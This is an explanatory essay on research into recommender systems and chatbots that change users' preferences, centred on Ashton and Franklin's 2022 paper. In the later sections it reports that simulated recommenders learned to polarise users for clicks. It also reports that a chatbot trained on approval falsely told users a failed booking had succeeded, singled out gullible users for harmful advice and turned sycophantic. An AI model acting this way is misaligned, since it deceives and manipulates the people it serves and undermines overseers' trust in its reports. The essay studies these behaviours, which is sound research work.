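# Ashton and Franklin on AI incentives to manipulate human behaviour and preferences

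## The argument: systems that learn preferences also change them

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin's *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) is a seven-page paper about a side effect of software that learns what people want. A system that adapts to a person's tastes also acts on the person, and may change the tastes it was built to measure. Ashton and Franklin both worked at University College London at the time. Ashton later moved to Cambridge, where he studies algorithmic misconduct, according to his OECD.AI profile. The two presented the paper at SafeAI, an online workshop held in February 2022 alongside the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). CEUR Workshop Proceedings published it in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*.

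The paper began with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell wrote that a recommendation algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", and its environment is the user's mind. In the slides for their talk, Ashton and Franklin treat this as a case of the observer effect, in which measuring a thing disturbs it.

### Clicks and answers as evidence

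A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, products) to show a user, usually by predicting what the user will click or watch. Its makers can infer users' preferences from their behaviour (what economists call revealed preferences) or ask users directly (stated preferences). Commercial platforms mostly infer them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that platforms have largely given up systems based on users' ratings because they predict behaviour less well.

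Both kinds of evidence are flawed. People misreport what they like, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide, because people choose only among the options in front of them and do not always choose well. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, list five conditions that make choices more likely to diverge from a person's actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. A video feed that plays the next clip automatically probably meets several of these conditions.

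Users also change their behaviour to influence what the algorithm shows them. According to *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), observed behaviour depends on what users like, what they believe about the algorithm, and whether they are thinking ahead. If a user skips a celebrity story she would have enjoyed because she doesn't want to be shown many more, her recorded behaviour doesn't accurately reflect her taste.

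In a later paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022; meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences), Ashton and Franklin call "preference" an "unconscionably vague" term and admit that it sometimes covers beliefs or moods. They settle for defining it broadly as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. The vagueness matters because a recommendation can change what people know without changing what they like. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models recommendations as information about how much a user would value an item. On that model, a user who starts watching Korean films after a recommendation may simply have learned that they suit her.

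### The argument in steps

Put together from the abstract and the slides, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system infers what people want from what they do, and chooses what to show them accordingly.
2. What it shows them alters what they do.
3. What people do forms their preferences as well as expressing them.
4. The system then retrains on behaviour that its own earlier choices have affected.

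So when its predictions improve, there are three possible reasons. The system may have learned something about its users, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. The abstract calls it difficult to tell which. The slides say impossible. (Machine-learning researchers call the underlying loop auto-induced distributional shift: a change in the data a system receives that its own outputs caused.)

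Few people would dispute that recommendations alter behaviour, and platforms pay for them on that assumption. Yet many recommenders do not account for changes in the user. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of matrix factorisation, a widely known method that fills in a table of users' preferences for items and treats the entries as fixed over time. Any effect on the user is therefore a side effect that the algorithm does not represent.

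The argument depends mostly on the claim that behaviour forms preferences. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people often construct preferences on the spot, influenced by passing circumstances, and then attribute the result to a stable taste. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, describe a case in which people who have been thinking about the digits of their social security number offer very different sums for a bottle of wine. The effect of such an arbitrary starting point can persist through a series of later decisions. Ariely and Norton call this process "self-herding", in which a person looks at what she did before, infers that she must have liked it, and acts on that inference.

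Some of the older evidence for this link is flawed. In the classic experiment, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) draw attention to a problem that Chen and Risen had found in the design. Because ratings are noisy, the choice gives further evidence of which object the person preferred all along, and the second ratings would shift the same way even if that preference had not changed. Psychologists therefore faced Ashton and Franklin's problem even without an algorithm, because they could not distinguish existing preferences from new ones.

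If the link holds, a common defence of behavioural design gets weaker. Practitioners of "nudging", who rearrange the setting of a choice without removing any options, say they only influence behaviour. Franklin and colleagues reply that changing behaviour also changes preferences, so nudging may be more manipulative than its defenders suggest.

### A worked example

Suppose a user sees 100 items a week and clicks 10% of them, whether or not they are about cooking. In January the system shows her 20 cooking videos. She clicks 2 of these and 8 other items, so cooking makes up 20% of her clicks. By June it shows her 60 cooking videos, and she clicks 6 of these and 4 other items. Cooking now makes up 60% of her clicks, even though her taste has not changed. A system that measures interest by share of clicks would register a growing interest in cooking and show her still more of it.

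Dividing clicks by the number of videos on offer solves this version of the problem, since 2 out of 20 and 6 out of 60 are both 10%. It is harder when the rate changes too. Suppose that in June she clicks 9 of the 60 cooking videos, or 15%, while her rate on everything else stays at 10%. The system may have found the particular kind of cooking video she always liked. She may have moved into her first flat and need to feed herself. Or five months of cooking videos may have given her a taste for them. The click log could look the same in all three cases. A longer log of the same kind would not show which one happened, but other kinds of data would.

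| Further data | The system found what she already liked | She changed for her own reasons | The feed changed her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her click rate on cooking videos picked at random | Still about 10% | Higher | Higher |
| Her own report of her interest in cooking | As in January | Higher | Higher |
| Her cooking viewing in a month without recommendations | Falls back | Stays up | Stays up, or fades slowly |
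| Similar users whose feeds a coin toss kept at 20 cooking videos | No new interest in either group | New interest equally common in both groups | New interest rarer on the fixed feed |

Random recommendations, a direct question and a month's break can each help the platform tell an old taste from a new one. None of them shows where a new taste came from, except perhaps when it fades during the break. To find the source, the platform needs the comparison group, whose members still move into flats but don't get the extra cooking videos.

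The data are hard to collect. If 10 of her 100 weekly items are random and a fifth of the catalogue is about cooking, she sees two random cooking videos a week and, at the old rate, clicks one every five weeks. The platform would have to pool data from many users and give them worse recommendations in the meantime. Asking users directly is easier, and *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* recommends asking them what they believe about items they have not yet tried, which would help to separate a new taste from new knowledge. The abstract's "difficult" seems more accurate than the slides' "impossible", because the three explanations can be told apart, though only by experiment.

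### How a feed might change a taste

The slides list several mechanisms, starting on the supply side with popularity bias. A recommender shows popular items more often, so more people click them and they become even more popular. Because the algorithm is trained and tested on the same clicks, the data cannot reveal the distortion. Ashton and Franklin argue that a naive recommender will push everyone towards the same small set of content.

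In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) compared the popularity of a recommender's suggestions with the popularity of each user's past choices. The two matched well for check-ins at places in Tokyo. For two sets of film ratings and one of beer reviews, the suggestions were on average slightly less popular than the user's past choices. These results count against the idea that a recommender always pushes people towards popular items. They are not evidence against the claim about concentration, because a system can match every user's taste for popular items and still recommend the same ones to everyone. Ashton and Franklin's own objection also applies to the comparison. The film ratings come from MovieLens, itself a recommendation site, so earlier recommendations may have shaped the histories used to represent users' true tastes.

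The next effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. According to the slides, the more people see of a type of content, the more they accept and like it, which is a broader claim than the laboratory results support.

- In *Listen, Learn, Like!* people preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to melodies they had not heard, but hearing a melody two or eight times made no significant difference.
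- Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition raised the ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant smells and left unpleasant and very pleasant ones where they were.
- The effect is reliable at about ten presentations, according to the review of earlier work in *Headlines win elections*, and for some kinds of stimulus it reverses at thirty or more.

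A feed would then have most influence over tastes that are still weak. Another gap in the evidence is that these experiments mostly repeat the same stimulus, whereas a feed shows a hundred different cooking videos. The argument holds only if liking spreads from the item to the whole type, which repeating one melody cannot show.

An experiment on music is a closer example. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people who had rated a set of songs about three months earlier. Before each ten-second excerpt, a supposed recommender told the listener that they would like or dislike the song. The experimenters had set its accuracy at 80%, 50% or 20%. A "dislike" message lowered the ratings of songs people had liked by 0.781 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" message raised the ratings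 of songs they had disliked by 0.547 points. "Dislike" messages from the 80% system lowered the ratings of the liked songs by about a quarter of a point more than those from the 20% system.

Ratings thus moved towards the prediction, and would partly confirm the mistakes of a recommender that learned from them. This is good evidence that a system can contaminate its data. It is weak evidence that a system can change a lasting taste, because the listeners rated each excerpt straight after hearing it and weren't asked again a week later.

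The slides include choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been swapped for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice. In three of fifteen rounds, a card trick gave them the face they had rejected, and they failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time.

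Ashton and Franklin cite a version that used moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the state ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. When they turned the page, a lightly glued slip came away and exposed reworded statements beneath, so that "forbidden" now read "permitted" beside the same rating. Each participant then read aloud and explained three answers, two of which had been reversed.

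Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their first view at least once. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, since participants accepted nearly a third of the reversals at the very ends of the scale.

The slides say that participants would often alter their views to match the false record. This overstates the result a little, because Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of each session and could only speculate about whether the new opinions would have lasted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that other studies have found people liking a rejected option more after such a swap, but those studies measured preferences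 within seconds. Recommenders also don't falsify users' answers as the experimenters did, and the nearest everyday equivalent may be a label that tells a user what she likes. The experiment also weakens one of the remedies in the table above, since people who will defend an opinion they never gave are unreliable judges of how their own tastes have changed.

Ashton and Franklin argue that popularity bias and exposure together make users more alike, because users see a narrow selection, and that similar users are easier to predict. They say this change is often unintended but still benefits the system's owners.

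Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated such a loop with eight recommenders, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. Simulated users took an item from the recommended list with a set probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommenders were retrained every month for two years. On the Amazon data, users grew more alike over time. With three of the recommenders, the average overlap between two users' purchases was more than twice as high when users always followed recommendations as when they never did. With one of the three, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in the researchers' illustration, were 36% higher when users followed recommendations 80% of the time instead of 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. On the Last.fm data, where the catalogue is far larger relative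 to the number of users, overlap hardly changed.

Each user's own consumption also narrowed as the months passed, on both datasets and at every level of reliance on the recommender. This is not strong support for the argument, because consumption narrowed among users who ignored the recommender too. That is not surprising, since the simulation drew 80% of their independent options from items that were already popular or that they had already consumed. The simulation tracks what people consume and has no separate measure of what they like, so it supports the claim about predictability better than the claim about preference.

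### Behaviour as evidence in value alignment

Ashton and Franklin connect this to value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Russell has proposed three principles for it. The machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it should start out uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. One technique that fits these principles is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour the reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a program a reward and lets it find the behaviour that maximises it.

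To do so, it has to assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is that they are "noisily rational", meaning that the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(R), where R is the option's value to the person. Suppose a learner in the cooking example treats each click as a free choice between cooking and everything else. In January, with 2 clicks against 8, it estimates the value of cooking relative to the rest at ln(2/8), or about −1.4. In June, with 6 against 4, it estimates ln(6/4), or about +0.4. The estimate has risen by about 1.8, although the user's taste hasn't changed. A more careful learner accounts for how many videos of each kind were on offer and estimates a difference of zero both times. But if the feed has changed R itself, the careful learner will estimate the new value correctly without being able to detect that the feed produced it.

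Inferring preferences from behaviour is uncertain even when the system doesn't influence that behaviour. As Franklin and colleagues point out, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that observation alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are. Someone who keeps clicking cooking videos may like them and choose well, or dislike them and choose badly. Telling these apart requires extra assumptions, and when the system also influences the clicks, its effect is another unknown.

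Franklin and colleagues conclude that aligning AI with human preferences is "futile" unless its designers acknowledge that AI can change those preferences. Russell was aware of this problem, since his remark prompted the paper, and a machine that modelled its own influence could in principle discount behaviour it had caused. But the three principles, at least as the slides give them, do not settle whether a machine that has changed a user should serve the wishes the user had in January, before developing any special interest in cooking, or those the user has in June.

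## How a system gains an incentive to change its users

A recommender can change people's tastes as a by-product of predicting what they like. It can also change them because users with altered tastes raise its score. Nobody has to intend this. If developers train a system to get clicks, and changing users is one way to get them, the system may learn to change users.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

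Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for changes in a system's data caused by its own outputs. If a crash predictor is trained in summer and used in winter, snow changes its data, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor's outputs did not cause the snow.

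A recommender can cause ADS in two ways:

- It can change who uses the service. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. In symbols, P(x) changes, where x is the user.
- It can change what a given user likes. People who have seen a false news story tend to find it more credible afterwards, and so may take more interest in similar stories. Here P(y|x) changes, where y is what the user clicks.

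A preference shift is a change in what an individual user likes. When moderates leave a site, its average reader becomes more extreme even though no reader has changed, so figures for the whole audience can't show whether a feed alters tastes.

ADS is not bad in itself. A collision-warning system predicts a crash, and the driver brakes and avoids it. The warning makes the prediction false, as its designers intended. Krueger and colleagues also give a harmful case from medicine. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors trusted the prediction of lower risk and treated these patients less aggressively, the risk would rise.

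The designers of a news recommender want it to make accurate predictions about the users they already have. A system can instead score well by making its users more predictable, which Krueger and colleagues call a form of cheating.

### When changing a user pays

Ashton and Franklin define an incentive by the system's score rather than its motives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, and absent otherwise. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a program could score higher on a test by memorising the answers, but developers keep the test data out of its training, which hides the incentive.

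Suppose a user clicks half of the ordinary items she sees. She clicks only 30% of polarising items, but after seeing five of them she clicks 80% of all later items. A system that shows her only ordinary items gets 0.5T clicks on average over T items. A system that starts with five polarising items gets 1.5 + 0.8(T − 5) on average.

| Items shown (T) | Clicks, ordinary items only | Clicks, five polarising items first |
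|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.5 |

Shifting the user yields more total clicks from the ninth item onward. A system that counts only the next click compares the ordinary item's 0.5 chance of a click with the polarising item's 0.3, so it always shows the ordinary item. If the platform judges that system by a month's clicks, the incentive to polarise is present but hidden.

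Many systems fall between these extremes and multiply the value of each click by a discount factor γ for every step before it arrives. For a user who never leaves, shifting her yields more discounted value if 0.3(1 − γ⁵) + 0.8γ⁵ is more than 0.5, which requires γ above about 0.83.

Krueger and colleagues found that training on the next click, a simple safeguard, can fail. They built a small game in which one choice earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should always make that choice, and their simplest learners did.

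The result changed when they added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At intervals it scores the learners, replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is trained to maximize only its current round's reward, but one that happens to give up the half point does better in later rounds, so it scores well and gets copied. In large populations, learners often learned to give up the half point.

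Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed without any population. In three of five runs it made the sacrifice 80–90% of the time, even though the researchers had set the weight on future rewards to zero. The learner tended to repeat its last action, so it usually made the sacrifice in rounds that an earlier sacrifice had already improved, which led it to overestimate the sacrifice's value.

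### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the type of article for the top slot, and the user clicks on something according to her interests. The top article makes users of her type more interested in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interested them. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 learners and a checkpoint every ten steps, and compared them with matched trials that did not use it.

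With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner. Users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

The extra shift appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. If so, the problem could get worse as recommenders improve, though the 60% figure comes from this toy model and is weak evidence of where the threshold would be in a real system.

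### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Researchers can also look for an incentive before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, its score and the other relevant variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. For a recommender, one path runs straight from posts to clicks. Another runs:

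posts → user's opinion → clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive when influencing something is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues define this by imagining that the system could choose how its posts affect the user's opinion separately from how they affect everything else. If that choice would change the expected score under every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

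They prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. The opinions the user held before she saw any posts also affect her clicks, but no path runs from the decision to them, so the system has no such incentive on them.

If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, but a path means only that some numbers consistent with the diagram would produce an incentive. In the click example, the path exists with either eight or nine items, but the system gains from polarising the user only with nine. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of incentives.

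### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) applied the path test to recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise long-run reward. Such a system typically records a user's recent clicks, which only partly reveal her interests. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's record is the same for both, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics next.

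They therefore add the user's hidden interests to the diagram. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks and so later rewards. User tampering occurs when a recommender changes a user's opinions or tastes as part of a strategy to increase long-run engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *learnable* if changing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation but not on a live platform, where exploitation would therefore be hard to prove.

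Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The users were strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong-left user initially clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, her chance of clicking left-wing posts rose on average, up to a limit of 75%, and the same applied in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

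They trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 and tested it over 10,000 episodes for each user. With left-wing users it followed a clear pattern:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tried centrist and left-wing posts and recorded the response.
2. For the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked.
3. For the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often.

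Right-wing users got the same strategy with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the simulation did not allow to be polarised, got posts that suited her existing tastes. The recommender also used the three-stage strategy on users who had not appeared in training.

Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks from the strong-left user if her tastes didn't change. If eight right-wing posts were enough to move her to the 75% limit, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

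Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first third of the episode and then recommended only from the source that had done best. They find it worrying that training kept settling on the tampering strategy even though this policy earned similar rewards. But around a third of the random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised partisan users, though by chance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender could earn without polarising anyone.

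### Whether real feeds shift people

The main objection to both simulations is that they assume a recommender can change its users, which is the claim that most needs proof. Krueger and colleagues say that their users change "by construction", and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulation. The simulations show that some learning systems will exploit users who can be profitably changed, but not that real people can be changed this way or that current recommenders have learned to do it. Both papers recognise that a system may have an incentive and never act on it.

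Randomised experiments on feeds address part of this objection. They can show that a ranking changes people, but not that a recommender learned to change them because doing so increased its reward.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) did not change.

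Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is likely because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. If so, it would be harder to find a user's original taste by turning recommendations off for a while. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, which could partly explain the asymmetry.

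A larger experiment did reduce hostility between parties. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. They tested five rankings designed to favour constructive or informative posts, such as those likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy with the other side.

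The two results are compatible because one experiment tested a commercial ranking and the other tested rankings meant to reduce hostility. Both effects are small, but they are evidence that feeds can shift some political attitudes, which supports the weaker half of the simulations' assumption.

Evidence about YouTube is less favourable to the assumption. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people. In the three main experiments, participants used an imitation of YouTube and chose from real recommendations that the researchers had rearranged. After each video, one group saw three suggestions on the same side of the issue as the video and one on the other side, while a second group saw two of each.

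The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. For instance, the share of liberal videos among those conservatives watched was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced suggestions. Opinions on gun control and the minimum wage barely changed, and the few significant effects were no larger than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, whereas users on X were exposed to an algorithm for seven weeks. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from longer use or on a small group of susceptible people.

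A system has this incentive only if the users it changes also click more. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, come closest to testing this. They re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Increasing hostile political content lowered people's ratings of the other party by 2.48 points out of 100, and reducing it raised them by 2.11 points. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

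A week may be too short for changed feelings to affect engagement. X's algorithm did increase engagement in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, but it also chose more popular posts, so the change in opinions may not have caused the increase. In the click example, the 80% figure has the least evidence behind it.

### Language models trained on approval

Researchers can train a chatbot on users' approval and see whether it learns to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

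Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they could not see the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and treated the rest much as before. This would make the behaviour hard to find by checking average conversations. Identifying gameable users was probably easier than it would be in practice, because their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users' notes described them as independent.

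The incentive also survived an attempt to suppress the behaviour. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) said the team had used another model to screen harmful conversations out of the training data. Even then, the chatbot might discourage a user from making a booking instead of lying about a failed one. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring.

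Compared with the feed experiments, this is better evidence that a learner will pursue an incentive to manipulate, but all of its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger requires only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice, which is plausible. A bigger limitation for Ashton and Franklin's argument is that in most of these conversations the chatbot won approval on the spot, without a lasting change in the user. The closest case to a lasting change was advice about risky actions, where the chatbot persuaded hesitant users to go ahead and they then rated it more highly because they had enjoyed themselves. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

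Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has since added evidence from human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training can increase this tendency. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model can learn to give agreement higher scores, and training on those scores can make the chatbot agree more often with false premises.

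Human ratings seem to have this bias. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A separate study of 11 models found that in 48% of cases the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

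So the incentive to please does not depend on simulated users. But sycophancy differs from user tampering, because the model adapts its answers to the user's opinion and can earn approval without changing that opinion. Repeated agreement might still make people more certain of what they already think. If it also affected what they wanted, that would be a kind of preference shift.

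## Which changes of preference count as manipulation

People's preferences change all the time, often in ways they welcome. A recommender that introduces someone to jazz has changed her preferences but hasn't necessarily wronged her. Franklin, Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation.

Ashton and Franklin need to distinguish manipulation from other changes of preference because they define preferences broadly, to include all *conative* states. These are mental states directed at bringing something about in the world rather than describing it, such as desires, goals, habits and emotional reactions. Almost anything a platform shows will change some preference in this sense, so a rule against changing preferences would forbid nearly all of it.

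Franklin and colleagues accept preference changes that come from learning or deliberate work on one's own character, and reject those that come from manipulation or induced addiction. They take their reason from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence interferes with people's autonomy because they cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences.

### Whether manipulation must be hidden

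In their September 2022 paper on meta-preferences, Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission and in a way that reduces her autonomy. They no longer require it to be secret. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum had argued that manipulation is covert by definition, because it exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making without their noticing. Ashton and Franklin instead agree with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that someone can manipulate you even if you know about it and understand how it works.

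They don't argue for this at length, but it fits the rest of their account, since knowing about an influence is different from permitting it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip. A man may see that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty and still cancel his holiday.

The word "deliberate" is harder to apply, because Ashton and Franklin originally worried about software that changes people without anyone intending it. Either this account leaves out their main case or a machine can act deliberately. "Permission" raises another problem, because a platform would have to know which changes its users want.

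### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin's answer to the problem of permission begins with meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A person can enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. They set out four combinations:

| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad that she does | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
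| She wishes that she didn't | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Clicks can show at best which column an item belongs in. A system that maximises clicks will therefore treat guilty and righteous pleasures alike.

People also have preferences about what they will like in the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a cuisine. Ashton and Franklin say that a recommender would wrong someone by changing his preferences against such a wish, or by preventing him from fulfilling it. A food app that learned from the author's past orders might never show him a mushroom, and would then fail him by leaving his preferences as they are.

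A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences change. The same man might happily learn to like mushrooms on a cookery course, but object if the app made him like them by hiding every other dish. He would end up with the taste he wanted either way, so his wish to like mushrooms cannot explain why he would object only to the app's method.

Ashton and Franklin give meta-preferences this role partly because they are more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that too. A common alternative is to serve the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and had time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in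 the more emotional parts of their lives. They concede that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A platform would need to know what its users' preferences and meta-preferences are and how strongly they hold them.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger (2023) focus more on the system in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. David Krueger had earlier helped to introduce the idea of auto-induced distributional shift. The paper identifies four "axes" on which definitions of manipulation differ, but does not adopt a single definition.

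| Axis | Definition | A way to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person would raise the system's reward in training | Draw a causal diagram and look for an instrumental control incentive | It is often unclear which variables and arrows belong in the diagram |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were reasoning or planning towards some objective | Alter the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts | Researchers do not agree on what counts as planning |
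| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Ask her, or test whether she can predict what the system will do | She may be mistaken, and it is unclear how much she must know |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the system's action | Compare her with an estimate of how she would have changed without it | People disagree about which changes are bad |

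A system can have intent in this sense without having a mind. Ashton has proposed a test, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The simulated recommender that showed right-wing posts to left-wing users until they became more partisan could have shown other posts, and it gained clicks. Whether it foresaw the change is less clear, because Q-learning does not build an explicit model of the user.

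The answer is clearer if we imagine that the system's actions had different effects. If posts had no effect on users' tastes, showing left-wing users right-wing posts would only have lost clicks, and training would have discouraged it. The strategy worked only because it changed users' tastes. That seems close enough to "deliberate" for Ashton and Franklin's account to cover it.

The two papers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert, even though Ashton worked on both. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must be. They argue that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. But they describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and a guilt trip does not do that, since the man with the disappointed mother can still go on holiday. Ashton and Franklin's earlier account handles this case better, although it depends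 on the idea of reducing autonomy, which they do not define.

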